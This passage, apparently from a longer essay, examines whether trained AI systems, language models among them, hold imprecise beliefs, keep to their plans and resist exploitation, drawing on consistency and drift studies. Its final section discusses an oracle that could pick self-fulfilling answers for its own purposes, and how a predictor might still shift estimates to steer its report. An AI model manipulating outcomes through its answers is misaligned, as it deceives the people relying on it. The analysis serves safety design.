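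Another commenter asked whether the theory would still work with a less pessimistic decision rule, because it relies on worst cases to represent predictors. The theory describes a predictor by a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction of the agent's policy. If the agent acts against the prediction, it receives an extremely high reward, called "Nirvana". To avoid giving this reward, Murphy always picks an environment with a correct prediction. The replies were that some other decision rules reduce to the worst-case rule, and that a best-case rule could use an extremely bad outcome in place of Nirvana. Neither reply covers every rule an agent might use, so replacing the worst-case rule could require a different way to represent predictors.

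There is also a practical objection. Finding a worst case means evaluating every possibility, but an agent with limited computing power would prefer to ignore most of them. The update adds more computation. In the urn, the agent only has to remember what yellow would have paid, but after a long series of observations, it needs the expected value, under every a-measure it has stored, of what its plan would have earned on all the branches that didn't happen.

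## Language models and other trained agents

The designers of an infra-Bayesian agent give it a set of hypotheses and a rule for updating them. Machine-learning developers usually specify neither, and instead adjust a neural network's parameters until it predicts text well or earns high rewards. To ask whether such a system keeps to its plans, one first has to say what it would mean for it to have imprecise beliefs.

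### What would count as a set of beliefs

A language model assigns a single probability distribution over the next word. Suppose a model is continuing a record of coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 1/2. It could be assigning all its probability to the coin being fair, or spreading it evenly over every possible bias. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that a single next-step distribution can't distinguish these cases, but longer continuations can. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, where a first head makes another more likely.

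The longer continuations show how the model weights the possible biases. An agent with such weights has a single distribution over everything, so even these continuations don't reveal a credal set, which would include the possible biases without weighting them.

Developers can also build a credal set explicitly. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, for instance from different random starting points. Averaging the networks' probabilities gives a single distribution, but a system that accepts a bet only when it is favorable under every network's probabilities treats them as a credal set. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) discusses another method, credal Bayesian deep learning. The designer chooses several priors over the network's parameters and several likelihoods, which link the parameters to the data. The system applies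 Bayes's rule to every pair of prior and likelihood, then keeps the resulting posteriors and all their mixtures.

With three priors and four likelihoods, the set has up to 12 corners after one observation. If the system repeats the procedure after a second observation, it applies all four likelihoods to each corner and gets up to 48. Some of these combine one likelihood for the first observation with a different one for the second, much as a rectangular set lets a coin's bias change between tosses.

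A language model can also output a range, for example that a candidate has a 20% to 60% chance of winning. The range expresses an imprecise belief if the model declines to trade at prices inside it. If the model instead buys just below 0.40 and sells just above it, it is acting on a point estimate.

Answers that vary with wording differ from imprecise probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three versions of the same question. If the forecaster trades on these numbers, a trader can sell it a ticket for 0.69 under the wording it rates at 0.7 and buy the ticket back for 0.51 under the wording it rates at 0.5. The forecaster loses 0.18 whatever happens, while an agent with a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 0.7 would decline both trades. Mahtani, who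 considers erratic betting typical of imprecise belief, could still see a resemblance. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to let the model decline trades and see whether it does.

### Whether training removes exploitable behaviour

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out a well-known argument that capable systems will end up with precise beliefs, whatever beliefs they start with.

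1. According to certain theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility.

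Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes the agent's preferences are complete.

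An agent that follows maximality with a credal set has incomplete preferences. Its preferences permit trades that lose it money for certain, as when it paid to give up both of Elga's bets, but they never require those trades. Thornley's agent avoids such losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Petersen's choice rule is based on the same idea. This policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices.

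This reply doesn't protect a maximin agent. Such an agent ranks every gamble by its smallest expected value, so its preferences are complete, but they violate another axiom, independence. Thornley notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 arguments for independence assume complete preferences, which a maximin agent has. To defend such an agent, one has to let it stick to a plan or count payoffs on branches that didn't happen.

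In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic offered a short theorem about an agent that states how much it would pay to move from one situation to another. If nobody can profit by moving this agent through a series of situations and back to the first, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic thought it unreasonable to expect an informal description of a theorem to list every assumption, but agreed that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals at all. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) had already defended the weaker claim in its title.

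*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) is about an agent that cares only about the final state and whose current state and action fully determine what happens next. Since the agent's actions have no uncertain results, a theorem for this setting can't show whether an agent needs one probability distribution or may have several.

Even if training eliminated every dominated policy, the trained agent might not have a single distribution. In a finite problem where the agent can randomise, the best maximin plan also maximises expected utility for some distribution in the agent's credal set, if that set is closed and convex. But this distribution can change from one problem to the next. A network could therefore learn an undominated policy for each of Ellsberg's two problems, even though no single distribution explains a strict preference for known odds in both.

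A language model's training may push it towards precision more directly. The usual training loss depends on the single probability the model gave to the word that came next. Heitzig (2026) notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that sets of probabilities are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives honest reports the best expected score. A model might therefore learn to report single probabilities even if no trader ever exploits it.

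### Learning a plan or planning again

Whether a trained system abandons its plans may depend on what training selects. Suppose a developer trains a network to handle the two-toss contract. An adversary picks the coin in each episode, and the developer optimizes the policy for the best worst-case average over whole episodes. The best policy is to keep the contract, since its worst case of 0.32 is higher than both offers to buy it. The trained network still keeps the contract after the first toss, because training fixed that response as part of the whole policy. A system that stores the range of possible coins and optimizes for the worst case again after the first toss would sell.

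This conclusion rests on a theoretical argument and depends on how training works. If the adversary can change the coin after the first toss, the network learns to sell for 0.30 immediately. Ordinary training has no adversary, and the developer draws episodes from one distribution. The policy with the best average return is a Bayesian policy for that distribution, so it is dynamically consistent for the same reason as other Bayesian policies, without imprecise beliefs.

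A network can also learn to replan at every step. Developers often give a language-model agent a record of the episode so far and have it write out its reasoning before each action. Such an agent can reconsider its plan at each step, even if its training rewarded whole episodes.

The available evidence doesn't settle the question. The tests of the infra-Bayesian implementation included no multi-step plans. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts and mention exploitable decisions as a topic for future work.

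### Forecasts that contradict one another

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. They turned questions from prediction markets and news articles into groups of logically related questions and asked the forecaster each question separately. They then calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They counted a failure when this profit reached the amount a trader could guarantee from probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. The table gives the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini on five of the ten checks.

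| Check | What consistency requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording doesn't change the probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 47% | 45% |

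Newer models may do better. Among the forecasters tested, those with smaller violations of the conditional check also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. But making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers using arbitrage between its forecasts on related questions, which reduced its failures on the checks they targeted but didn't reliably help on others. A forecaster can also pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by always answering 50%, which gives no information about the questions.

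These tests treat each answer as a price at which the forecaster will both buy and sell, so they detect incoherent precise beliefs. An agent with a credal set could fail them without being exploitable. If it will pay at most 0.2 for a ticket on P and at most 0.4 for a ticket on "not P", its answers add up to 0.6, but nobody can profit from this because the agent hasn't agreed to sell at those prices. To test for imprecise beliefs, one would have to ask for buying and selling prices separately and check whether any distribution satisfies all of them.

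### Predictions that drift without evidence

A model that continues a series of observations by generating more of them learns nothing about the world, so its later predictions should match its first one on average, as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 simulated coin tosses and then generated 25 or 100 more. With 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 didn't for two of the three coins. With 100, models deviated more often. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models weren't Bayesian when they learned from examples in a prompt.

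Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions, which let them read a model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. They told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in a row. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few answers from separate, ordinary runs into the prompt reduced the drift. So did further training that penalised differences between the model's immediate prediction and its predictions up to five answers later.

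A Bayesian must have a stable average, but a model with a stable average isn't necessarily Bayesian or right. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 78% when it was asked normally to 50% when it had to answer repeatedly, and returned to 78% with five earlier answers in the prompt. Kim and colleagues also found that reducing drift didn't always improve calibration. Their results show that training can reduce a particular inconsistency when the loss targets it, but not that training for other purposes would do the same.

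*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to models that reason step by step or debate with a copy of themselves. It measures whether a model's starting probability predicts whether that probability will go up or down, as it would if estimates of 0.7 usually rose and estimates of 0.3 usually fell.

A trader can profit on average from a model whose probabilities drift, but may lose in any one case. If the model's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on average, for example, the trader can buy tickets from it early and sell them back later. The test is also unsuitable for lower probabilities, because these can be certain to fall without exposing the agent to a sure loss, as in prisoner A's case.

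### Ambiguity and reversed plans

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is closer to the topic of imprecise beliefs. In its experiment, language models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

This choice alone doesn't rule out a precise distribution. A model that gave the winning colour a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn would also choose the known one every time, which is why Ellsberg used a pair of choices. The models' training text probably includes discussions of his urns, so they may be repeating an answer from it. One of two methods of steering the models towards sadness made Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B more neutral between the urns. The information about the urns hadn't changed, so these models' choices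 don't depend only on that information.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tests whether models act on the probabilities they report. It reports that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, and it uses those decisions to estimate each model's aversion to risk. But imprecise beliefs could produce the same pattern. Suppose a contract pays 1 for success and costs 1 for failure, and a model accepts only when its stated chance of success is above 0.6. The model may have a single probability and dislike risk, or it may be a maximin agent whose range of probabilities extends 0.1 below the stated figure.

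*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) replaces numerical probabilities with verbal expressions of uncertainty. The researchers first infer how a model interprets an expression by having it choose between the expression and a number. Prospect theory, a psychological model of risky choice, didn't consistently explain the models' decisions, though it worked better for larger models. Unstable responses to verbal uncertainty can come from either imprecise beliefs or precise beliefs that are inconsistent.

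None of these studies gives a model a plan and then a chance to abandon it. None of the work on trained systems described here tests for sure loss in an agent with an explicit credal set, though someone may have run such a test.

Language models would be convenient subjects for both experiments. An experimenter could have a model plan a bet on Ellsberg's urn, tell it the drawn ball isn't yellow, and ask it to choose again. The experimenter could also restart the model from the same point for each possible message. A person hears only one message, so the experimenter can't see directly whether they would have declined a good bet whichever message they heard.

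### When repeated updates settle

Caprio and colleagues ask when an agent that keeps updating a credal set reaches one that further updates leave unchanged. They prove that such a stable set exists if two conditions hold. The first is that the space of possibilities is compact, which for a range of numbers means closed and bounded. The second is that small changes to a credal set cause only small changes to its update. If every update also brings any two credal sets sufficiently closer together, there is only one stable set, and the agent approaches it from any starting point.

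They apply these results to credal Bayesian deep learning with fixed evidence, where the system updates repeatedly on the same data. In their illustration, three normal priors with means of 2, 3 and −2 converge because each update counts the same data again. If the data consist of ten observations, each with a variance of 1, and the prior has a variance of 2, one update leaves a standard deviation of about 0.31. After ten updates on the same data it is about 0.10, as if there had been 100 observations.

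Caprio and colleagues say that, under certain conditions, two sets that are close become closer with each update. This isn't generally true if we measure closeness by the difference between probabilities. Suppose two agents give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and then see evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their probabilities rise to 0.31 and 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

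They acknowledge that evidence usually changes from step to step, and propose a version in which each event gets the lowest probability that any possible evidence would give it. For their results to apply, they require the same evidence to give every event its lowest probability. But evidence that gives an event its lowest probability gives the opposite event its highest, so the condition can hold only if all the possible evidence would lead to the same beliefs.

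A stable set doesn't protect an agent's plans either, as the two-toss contract shows.

### An oracle whose answer changes the outcome

Heitzig considers an oracle, a system that only answers questions, whose answer affects what happens. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes the startup's actual probability of success. Choosing among these answers would therefore mean choosing the startup's chance of success, and a capable system might learn to make such choices for its own purposes. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance.

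A recipient may act on any subset of the reported set. Heitzig therefore requires the set to consist of exactly the probabilities that could result from acting on one of its subsets, including the empty subset, which represents no answer. Adding values to a set can only add possible reactions, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it.

Suppose the startup's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. In Heitzig's numerical model, announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on towards 0.1, which is self-fulfilling. If the oracle reports intervals, and everyone responds to a range as they would to its midpoint, it answers "0.1 to 0.4", the range from that self-fulfilling value to the chance without an answer. Heitzig also gives a rule whose interval includes every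 self-fulfilling value. In a version of the example where ambiguity unsettles the founder, that rule gives 0.1 to 0.9.

This interval comes from the effect of the announcement, not from a lack of evidence. The oracle has a precise estimate of what will follow each possible answer. After it announces "0.1 to 0.4", that estimate is about 0.18, and the oracle could buy and sell tickets at that price, so the interval isn't a credal set in the betting sense. Having precise estimates also makes training easier, because developers can score the underlying predictor on single probabilities while a separate search finds the interval.

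Heitzig argues that a fixed rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the designer still has to choose between the two rules and decide whether to allow only intervals. The answer also depends on the event's estimated chance if the oracle gives no answer, and a small change in that estimate can change the answer a lot. If the estimate is 0.79, the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.79, and if it is 0.81, the oracle reports 0.81 to 0.90. A predictor that could shift the estimate slightly could therefore still choose between two very different reports. The estimate is hard to check because outcomes test only the answer the oracle gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to other possible answers.
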